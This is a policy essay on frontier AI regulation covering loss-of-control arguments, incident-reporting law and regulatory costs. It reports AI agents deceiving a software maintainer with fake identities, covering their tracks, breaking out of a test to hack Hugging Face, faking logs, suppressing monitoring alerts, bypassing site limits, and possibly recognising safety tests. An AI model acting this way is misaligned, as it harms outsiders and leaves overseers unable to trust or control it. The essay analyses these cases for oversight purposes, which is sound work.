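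On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model, with machine-checked proofs. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than the exponential time designers hope an attack will need. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum methods. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

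In the same week, US officials urged organisations to switch faster for a different reason. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, which Britain's cybersecurity agency says are separate from Anthropic's work. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They could recommend a remedy at once because NIST had spent eight years preparing one for a danger that many people then considered remote.

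Encryption had advantages that other narrow measures lack. Experts had known since the 1990s exactly which mathematical problems a quantum computer would solve, and a handful of standards bodies and software companies could change the encryption that billions of people use. But the switch to quantum-resistant encryption is unfinished, and attackers can get around the new methods through any system that still uses the old ones. Stronger encryption also doesn't stop an intruder from logging in with a stolen password and reading the decrypted data.

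The lattice results add the danger that AI may find weaknesses in the replacement while organisations are still installing it. The planners could not have predicted in 2016 when this danger would arise. NIST has partly prepared for it. One of its 2024 signature standards does not use lattices, and in 2025 it chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. A backup helps only if organisations can install it quickly, and many have not finished installing the first replacement.

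## Whether narrow measures reach loss of control

Patched software and DNA screening work the same way whether the attacker is a person or an AI system. A model acting against its operators would still need a flaw to break into a hospital's network and have to get synthetic DNA from a supplier. Other narrow measures, such as customer checks and the threat of prison, work only against people. Limits on access to a model also fail if the harm starts inside the company that built it, because that company always has access.

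Loss of control divides the five positions because, if the danger is the AI system itself, the first place to act is at the developer, possibly months before release. In his interview with Dean Ball for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that the best single predictor of someone's views on AI governance is often how plausible they find loss of control. People who think it very unlikely can stop at DNA screening and better software security, while those who put it at several per cent will want a rule that applies inside the company.

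### Why Ball thinks a rogue AI is unlikely

Ball expects superintelligence within 20 years, so his doubts don't depend on AI staying weak. He told Wiblin that an AI seeking resources and power would do better through trade than through violence. Wars are expensive and destroy wealth, and he considers businesses, not countries, the most successful conquerors of the modern era. He therefore thinks even a badly aligned AI would probably try to create economic value. Ball admits that this would make it very hard to tell a world that had solved alignment from one that had not.

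The argument is strongest while AI systems need people. Companies trade with workers and customers because they need them. A system that could run its own power stations and factories would have less reason to trade, and people who fear a takeover mostly worry about systems that capable.

Ball also thinks physical change is too slow for an overnight takeover. Wiblin asked whether armies might hand decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals, which would let an AI system stage a coup with weapons it already controlled. Ball, who had recently worked in the White House, replied that the armed forces struggle to use AI at all. He expects connecting their equipment to a common system to take 15 to 20 years or more. That is a good reason to doubt a sudden military coup, but it applies less to banks and power grids, which already depend on networked computers.

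Representative Don Beyer, who later co-wrote the draft SAFE AI Act, put the question to Ball in writing. He asked why Ball was sceptical of existential risk when Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and Mustafa Suleyman, all prominent AI researchers or executives, had expressed safety concerns for years. Apart from making an exception for biology, Ball gave three reasons for his scepticism:

- Alignment has progressed more than many researchers would have expected a decade ago. Ball does not consider it solved and doubts that it is the kind of problem anyone ever solves.
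- Knowledge is scattered around the world, and its owners guard it. A chip factory that uses AI agents will want firm guarantees that its data never reaches a competitor, so developers and customers will limit what each agent knows.
- Intelligence is very useful for solving practical problems, but its usefulness has limits.

### Four obstacles to a takeover

Ball argued in his newsletter that taking over the world involves too many difficult steps. An AI would have to obtain capital, deal with complex systems that even a superintelligence could not predict, discover knowledge that people deliberately hide, and get past human oversight. Ball's confidence comes from the combination of these obstacles, not from any one of them.

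The blogger Alon T. answers each point in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*. On capital, he cites ROME, an agent built by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, which started mining cryptocurrency during training without anyone asking it to. Another agent, Truth Terminal, came to hold more than $1 million in cryptocurrency after promoting a token on social media. On complexity, he points out that people reshape the world without predicting it perfectly, so an AI would only have to manage complex systems better than people do.

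Ball's example of hidden knowledge was TSMC, whose staff know things about making advanced chips that nobody has written down. Alon T. replies that nine TSMC engineers photographed confidential diagrams of a new manufacturing process in 2025, and that 48% of employees in a 2026 survey admitted putting sensitive company or customer information into chatbots. As for oversight, a superintelligence could deceive people in thousands of conversations at once.

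These examples show that the obstacles can sometimes be overcome, but some of them fall far short of a takeover. A million dollars would not buy a data centre, and a stolen diagram does not give anyone the practical skill to run a chip factory. Alon T. accepts that the argument about hidden knowledge has merit.

Ball's combined argument is stronger than any of its parts only if the obstacles are independent. Suppose each of the four obstacles would stop 90% of the AI systems that tried to take over. If the obstacles were independent, one system in 10,000 would get past them all. But the abilities that help a system raise money may also help it deceive a supervisor. Suppose a tenth of the systems are so capable that they have an 80% chance of getting past each obstacle, while the rest have a 2% chance. Each obstacle still stops about 90% of systems, but about 4% now get past all four, roughly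 400 times as many. Ball's claim that the usefulness of intelligence has limits amounts to doubting that any system would be that capable, and nobody has yet been able to test this.

### Passing the tests

Ball also argues that companies will invest in alignment because better-aligned models are better products. Alon T. thinks this confuses alignment with control. Control means using filters, monitoring and off switches to stop a system from doing what people don't want. Alignment means the system shares people's goals. Companies can demonstrate control to a customer, so the market rewards it. But nobody can yet prove that a model is aligned and not just behaving well while someone is watching.

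Some of the evidence for Ball's optimism has this weakness. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic (2025) also argued that its frontier models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute greatly to a later catastrophe. Such results are much less reassuring about models that can recognise a test than about models that cannot.

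Suppose one new model in ten would act against its operators if it got the chance, and that safe models always pass a safety test. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If more capable models recognise the test and it catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers that probability only to about 9%. The test would then provide almost no evidence that a model that passes is safe, though a failure would still be a clear warning.

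Ball expects people to get by, correcting mistakes as they find them. Alon T. agrees that this may work for current systems, but he objects that a capable enough system could prevent the correction, and that developers may not know which model is the first that could do so.

### The UK test of Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well AI agents can hack. An agent had to find a protected piece of data in the network. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). As usual in its hacking tests, it gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

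In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

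Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. It did so to finish a hard task. In some runs AISI had also misconfigured the instructions, so the task seemed impossible within the rules, but the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. This is evidence of a reckless disposition rather than a desire for power, so it has little bearing on Ball's argument about trade, which concerns an AI choosing a long-term strategy. It does weaken his claim about progress in alignment, and it shows that an AI can act against strangers without any plan to take over.

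In the test, a model also kept up a deception over many steps, though it failed to fool the maintainer. None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's test environment.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. This fraction does not estimate the rate in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off filters that the public versions of such models have, and because the nine runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

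### Replaying the incident

One possible defence of Mythos 5 is that it thought the maintainer was a fictional part of the exercise. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. During long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

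After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every sample. With an added section that told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would do harm.

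A regulator who tested Mythos 5 by asking it what is right would therefore have learned little about how it behaves. The model's reasons were also poor. For example, it often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. All the reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues judged clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would have justified carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it could mislead a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, because the monitor would find a justification there.

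The researchers then built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
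| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low figures for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, both newer than Mythos 5, may overstate how quickly alignment is improving, because newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. The difficulty of separating alignment from test recognition is the problem Alon T. described, and the models are still weak enough for researchers to notice it.

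The figure for GPT-6 Astra may be wrong in the other direction. In 89% of runs it stated that the results it received were fabricated, so it might behave better on the real internet.

When Mythos 5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical difficulties, whereas Opus 5 and the newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A model that avoids attacking only because it is difficult may attack more often as it becomes more capable. But all the scenarios were hacking exercises, and the researchers have no evidence on how far the results apply to other work.

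### Anthropic's October report

On October 9 Anthropic described milder behaviour by Claude in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on one of its own web tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company told the White House and the agencies about the incidents and cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

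The cases show Claude treating a restriction as something to work around outside hacking exercises too. They required less ability than the July attack, and Anthropic judged their real-world impact minimal. Anthropic found these examples and chose to publish them, so they do not show how common such behaviour is.

In a September review, Anthropic used Claude to examine 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The review followed four incidents in which Claude had reached the internet during misconfigured hacking tests. It found those four again and nothing else as serious. Severe misbehaviour therefore seems to be very rare across most of the company's transcripts but common in some kinds of difficult task.

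None of the incidents involved an AI system that its operators could not stop, so Ball can reasonably say that a rogue-AI catastrophe is still hypothetical. But the case for stronger rules no longer depends on an AI seeking power. An agent as reckless as Mythos 5 and much better at hacking could damage a power grid during an ordinary task. AISI concluded that harm may come from people who misuse public models and also from capable agents working inside a company or research institute, a description that fits the Hugging Face breach.

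### Measures aimed at the AI system

Several measures that supporters call narrow address loss of control, and all of them could be limited to a few companies and testing bodies. They differ in how forceful they must be to make much difference.

| Measure | Mild version | Version strong enough to matter | Does it stay narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing agents during tests | Company policy | Binding rules on internet access and live monitoring | Yes |
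| Security of model weights (a model's parameters) | Voluntary standards | Compulsory protection against spies, insiders and a model copying itself | Yes |
| Human oversight | A general duty to keep people in charge | Specific decisions that AI may not make alone, and a tested way to shut it down | Yes, in particular sectors |
| Outside evaluation of internal models | Testers whom the company invites | Compulsory access before internal use, with power to act on the findings | No, it becomes approval |
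| Limits on automated AI research | Reports on how much research AI does | A cap or a waiting period | No, it is pacing |

Containment would probably have prevented the July incident. AISI now requires a positive reason for giving an agent internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar system that stops an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A law requiring such precautions would leave companies free to build what they like. But it would offer less protection against finished products, because customers buy agents to work on the real internet.

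Securing model weights would have made no difference in July, because the agents never tried to leave the test environment. It matters more for a future model that might copy itself to computers its developer does not control, and it is worth doing anyway because it also prevents theft.

Human oversight worked in July, when a careful maintainer refused the code, but it may work less well against many attempts. If every maintainer rejected 99% of malicious changes and an agent approached 200 of them, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one accepted. A rule that a person must approve certain actions at a power station is still practical. A general duty to keep all frontier models under human control would be much harder to apply, because inspectors would need a standard for how much control is enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026)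 points to a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, and without that consensus inspectors could interpret the duty in very different ways.

Outside evaluation is the hardest measure to keep narrow. As long as it is voluntary, a company can skip it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). The company announced an agreement with METR one day after the Financial Times revealed this (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Evaluators can also cause incidents. In October 2026, agents in another company's alignment test probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data (Epoch AI, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, 2026).

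Making the tests compulsory would close the first gap. But if evaluators then found that an unreleased model attacked outsiders in 60% of scenarios, someone would have to decide whether its developer could keep using it. If the developer decides, the measure is only disclosure, even with evaluators embedded in the company. Letting a public authority decide would turn the measure into approval, required at an earlier stage than under most licensing proposals.

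Limits on automated research go further still. A model that does AI research could affect its successors. Anthropic has described agents in test scenarios altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Such behaviour would be serious in a laboratory that relied on AI to check its safety work. To enforce a limit, officials would need the power to tell a company to slow down, and no supplier or customer could do this for them.

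The first three measures limit the damage a misbehaving agent can do, and a reader who accepts Ball's estimate of the danger can reasonably stop there. Anyone who thinks loss of control is a serious possibility also needs the last two, which are narrow only in scope. Even approval depends on tests that capable models may recognise as tests, which is one reason some people would rather halt development than license it.

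## Whether reporting laws reveal danger in time

If models can recognise a test and behave well in it, their behaviour outside tests becomes more important evidence. Incident reporting is supposed to give governments that evidence. It is a very light form of regulation, because a developer only has to tell officials about something that has already happened. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 tested two reporting duties, one in California's SB 53 and one in the EU AI Act.

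### How the breach became public

While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack in June and July 2026, some of its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the test answers. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9, during the incident. But most of the attack came from an internal model that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

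The public first learned of the breach from its victim, Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its own agents were responsible.

Most of the detail came in late August, after OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. The company limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups' report is informative about the agents' behaviour, but they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

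### California's four categories

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which has to fit one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or copies them, without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality. For this law, that means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
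3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the first three. The fourth is harder to apply, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. In July it was less clear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to finish the task. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which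 makes deception much easier to argue.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's hacking ability increases catastrophic risk a little, and an attack that injured nobody falls far short of 50 deaths. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, said the breach "did not meet the threshold".

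Snow's reading is defensible, but he gave it before METR and Redwood had published their evidence about the logs. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception, or showed greater risk to the public, until someone has investigated it. Under the fourth category, the developer has to answer those questions before it knows whether it must report.

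A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to capture every security breach at an AI company. That is sensible, since reports of every stolen password would make it harder for officials to find the serious cases. But an attack on another company by hundreds of AI agents is not routine. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* justifies mandatory reporting as a way to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information".

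The California Legislature may have been thinking mainly of finished products, since the findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025) present incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts". But the reporting duty also covers models that a developer uses only internally, so the main obstacle in July was the requirement of serious harm.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's SB 53, so it would have been just as unclear under them whether the breach had to be reported. Neither law was in force in July. New York's shorter deadline applies only to incidents that a developer must report. Its regulators might use their rule-making power to clarify what counts as increased catastrophic risk, though they probably could not remove the statute's injury requirement. OpenAI's June proposal to write the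 three state laws into federal law would have applied the same definition nationwide unless Congress changed it. The company's leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the breach. That bill would also have required annual outside audits. An auditor might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment beforehand, but annual audits are too infrequent to alert officials to an attack within days.

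### A short report, two weeks later

Even if the breach had qualified, officials would have learned little from the report. Under the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES will publish an anonymised annual summary.

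Arnold and Llerena write that such a report would leave open how hard it was to escape from the test environment, whether similar incidents had happened before, how OpenAI noticed the breach, and how soon it warned the victim.

California's 15-day deadline was also too late to help. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on July 16, the day Hugging Face announced it, the report would have been due on July 31, ten days after OpenAI's public statement.

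A shorter reporting deadline would help little if the developer is slow to notice an incident, because California's 15 days start when the developer discovers it. Suppose a company takes 60 days to notice that its agents have attacked someone. Officials would hear by day 75 under the current rule, and by day 62 under a 48-hour deadline. If the company noticed in 30 days, officials would hear by day 45 even under the current rule.

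### The European definition

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
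- infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes the problem to how legislators drafted the Act. The original draft covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, such as a program that sorts job applications. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, the sets of parameters on which developers build AI systems. The new chapter relies on the old definition of a serious incident, which nobody had adapted to models. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined.

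Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a serious enough violation of fundamental rights. The only remaining ground for reporting is harm to property, but for AI systems "property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". It is less clear that this covers a model's attack on somebody else. LawAI argues that it does, partly because the guidelines give the example of "(self-)exfiltration", in which the model is itself the attacker and copies its own parameters out of a secure environment. But a model that copies itself is still breaching its own developer's security, so the example does not show that the duty covers attacks on others.

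The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer. Signatories promise to report if their model's involvement led, "directly or indirectly", to a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these duties. A company that ignores the Commission's interpretation therefore takes a considerable risk.

A broad reading also fits the purpose of reporting. The first objective listed in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers a parallel duty for high-risk systems, is an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot dangerous patterns.

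The other uncertainty is which models the Act covers. Broadly, it applies to models on the EU market, and the main attacker was an internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and because it was publicly released, it more naturally triggers the duty to report. LawAI argues that once an incident falls under the Act because of one covered model, the developer must report on every model that played a significant part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting.

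### One incident reported, another not

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European AI Office, though California's law may not have required a report. But OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the programming language Ruby, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

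A report on RubyGems might have been more useful than the one on Hugging Face. Regulators could have learned, about two months before the larger attack became public, that OpenAI's agents were attacking outside systems. This would have been possible only if OpenAI had quickly recognised that the RubyGems packages came from its own agents.

LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI reported one incident and not the other. OpenAI also had a weak incentive to report, because the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2. The incident it reported is the one that the victim made public, so it is hard to tell how much the legal duty contributed to the decision to report.

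American officials might still benefit from the European reporting duty. The Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, so California officials could one day learn from the Commission about an accident at a San Francisco company.

### Repairs to the definition

LawAI has proposed amendments to SB 53. The most important would replace the current tests for what must be reported with a list of events that a developer can observe. Developers would have to report an autonomous cyberattack by a model, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, the theft of an unreleased model's weights, or damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was hurt. Cal OES could add categories by regulation. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents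 by failing to look for them.

Another amendment would require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. SB 53 covers incidents only if they involve a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI has not published enough to show whether its internal model exceeded that threshold. The amendment would base the reporting duty on the developer rather than the model, the approach Ball and Ramakrishnan favour for frontier regulation in general.

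Developers would also report near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also defines an incident broadly, as an event that "did or could have caused harm".

| Event | SB 53 today | EU AI Act | SB 53 as LawAI would amend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents hack another company and nobody is hurt | Only if the fourth category applies | Yes, on LawAI's reading of the Commission's guidelines | Yes |
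| A foreign state steals an unreleased model's weights | Only if this leads to death or injury | Probably, if the Act covers the model before release | Yes |
| An agent tries to escape and monitoring stops it | Only if the fourth category applies | Unclear | Yes, as a near miss |
| A serious incident involves only an internal model | Same rules as for a released model | Uncertain | Same rules as for a released model |
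| A serious incident involves only a model below 10²⁶ operations | The state encourages a report but does not require one | The Act presumes that the duty applies above 10²⁵ | Yes |

Broader definitions would produce many more reports. Suppose frontier developers run 10 million agent tasks a month, and an agent gets around a control in one of every 10,000. That makes 1,000 reports a month. If only one is as serious as the Hugging Face breach, officials have to find it among 999 others. Arnold and Llerena would keep rapid reporting for a small group of the most severe events and let companies combine many of the others in periodic reports. A company still dealing with an incident could send a simple notice first and the details later.

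Companies may also report less if they expect a report to be used against them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting a serious incident in the EU is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that regulators could go further and shield companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do.

Companies might want this protection because their disclosures can be cited against them in lawsuits. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, calling its practices a public nuisance and its promises about safety deceptive. As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI replied that the suit singles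 it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Other developers may decide to publish less. But full immunity would let a reckless company avoid liability by reporting what it did. A narrower rule could prevent the report from being used as evidence in court while leaving the company liable for its conduct.

### Executive Order N-9-26

California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18. Its preamble mentions AI agents that had hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". The order left developers' reporting requirements unchanged, but it gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend amendments to state law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The agency also had to consider placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories, having them check companies'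 safety reports, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models.

The order also set deadlines for carrying out two laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. Under SB 813, the state will certify independent verification organisations, and the agency has to publish the criteria by May 2027. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, due by December 2027.

The recommendations, released on November 18, would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The recommendations would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

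The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists other recommendations that go well beyond disclosure: mandatory state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Until such a bill becomes law, a developer whose agents repeated the Hugging Face attack could make the same argument for not reporting it to California.

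### When reporting needs the power to investigate

The EU's law is much broader than California's, but its definition of an incident fits frontier developers poorly because legislators wrote it for a wide range of AI products. California's law is aimed directly at frontier developers, but it did not cover the breach because legislators set the level of harm too high. Either government could fix its definition without covering more of the economy or restricting what anyone builds.

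Investigators may need stronger legal powers to get the facts. LawAI's proposal would let Cal OES compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts to examine the systems involved, and order a developer to investigate particular questions. Companies would have to preserve evidence for five years. California's justice department already has general investigative powers, but they may not be enough. Members of Congress who asked OpenAI for key records got little, according to Mission Local, and Bonta's suit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. No court has yet tested that allegation. The limits OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood are better evidence, because they show that a company can keep voluntary investigators from examining its own conduct.

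Letting officials demand testimony and inspect a company's systems goes beyond light regulation, and officials could abuse those powers. But they can have the power to investigate without the power to forbid. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence after a plane crash but cannot ground aircraft, which is the FAA's decision. California could similarly give Cal OES the power to investigate now and decide separately whether anyone should be able to order a shutdown.

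## What regulation costs

Critics use the word "burden" for at least four costs of regulation, which come mostly from different rules. Responding to investigators' demands for documents mainly takes up a company's lawyers' time. If an official shuts down a model, the company could lose its main product, and users would lose access to the model.

| Cost | Rules that mainly cause it | Who bears it first |
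|---|---|---|
| Compliance spending | Documentation, testing and audits, especially in laws that cover many businesses | The covered companies |
| Delayed benefits | Approval before release, waiting periods, pauses | People who would have used the better model; developers also lose sales |
| Market concentration | Duties that cost about the same whatever a company's size; limits on open-weight release | Small developers, then customers with fewer suppliers |
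| Power for officials or leading companies | Discretion to block a model; standards that leading companies help to write | Companies out of favour, and the public |

A rule can impose a small burden of one kind and a large burden of another. An approval law for frontier models might require little paperwork but delay a useful model by months. A law covering every business that uses AI would hardly slow frontier development but could cost thousands of small firms money.

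### What the EU's data protection law did

Most of the measured evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the entry of new ones fell by half. The fall in entry may matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, and a market with half as many new apps will miss some successful ones. The paper estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, though that figure depends on its model of the market.

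In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

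Two studies of ordinary businesses, reviewed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found smaller effects. In one, technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. In the other, firms stored 26% less data, but their total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6% because data is a small part of most firms' costs. According to the review, the uneven distribution of the costs is a more robust finding than their size. When every firm has the same duties, small firms pay more relative to their size, and large firms gain from the resulting market concentration.

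### A threshold in French labour law

Legislators often try to prevent this by exempting small firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an old US federal labour law that generally exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from its record-keeping duties. But an exemption can discourage a firm from growing past the threshold.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, estimates how much labour rules reduce innovation in France, where many of them start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. In records of all French firms, the share producing new inventions dropped sharply just below that size. Firms just under the threshold also increased their innovation less than other firms did when demand for their products rose. The paper estimates that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profits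 and reduced innovation across the economy by a little over 5%. Almost all of the loss was in minor improvements. Firms that would face the rules anyway seemed to save their effort for larger breakthroughs.

### How much of this applies to frontier developers

The GDPR applies to millions of organisations, and a bakery with a mailing list has to learn the same basic privacy rules as Google. By contrast, Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten American firms that produce frontier models, which each cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The state frontier laws have revenue tests, so a small AI company has few duties or none under them.

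The GDPR also limited the collection of personal data, which apps and advertisers depended on. A requirement to publish a safety framework doesn't limit any comparable input, so the fall in new apps is a poor guide to SB 53's effects. It is a somewhat better guide to the effects of rules that restrict training or open release, because those rules limit what a newcomer can build or offer.

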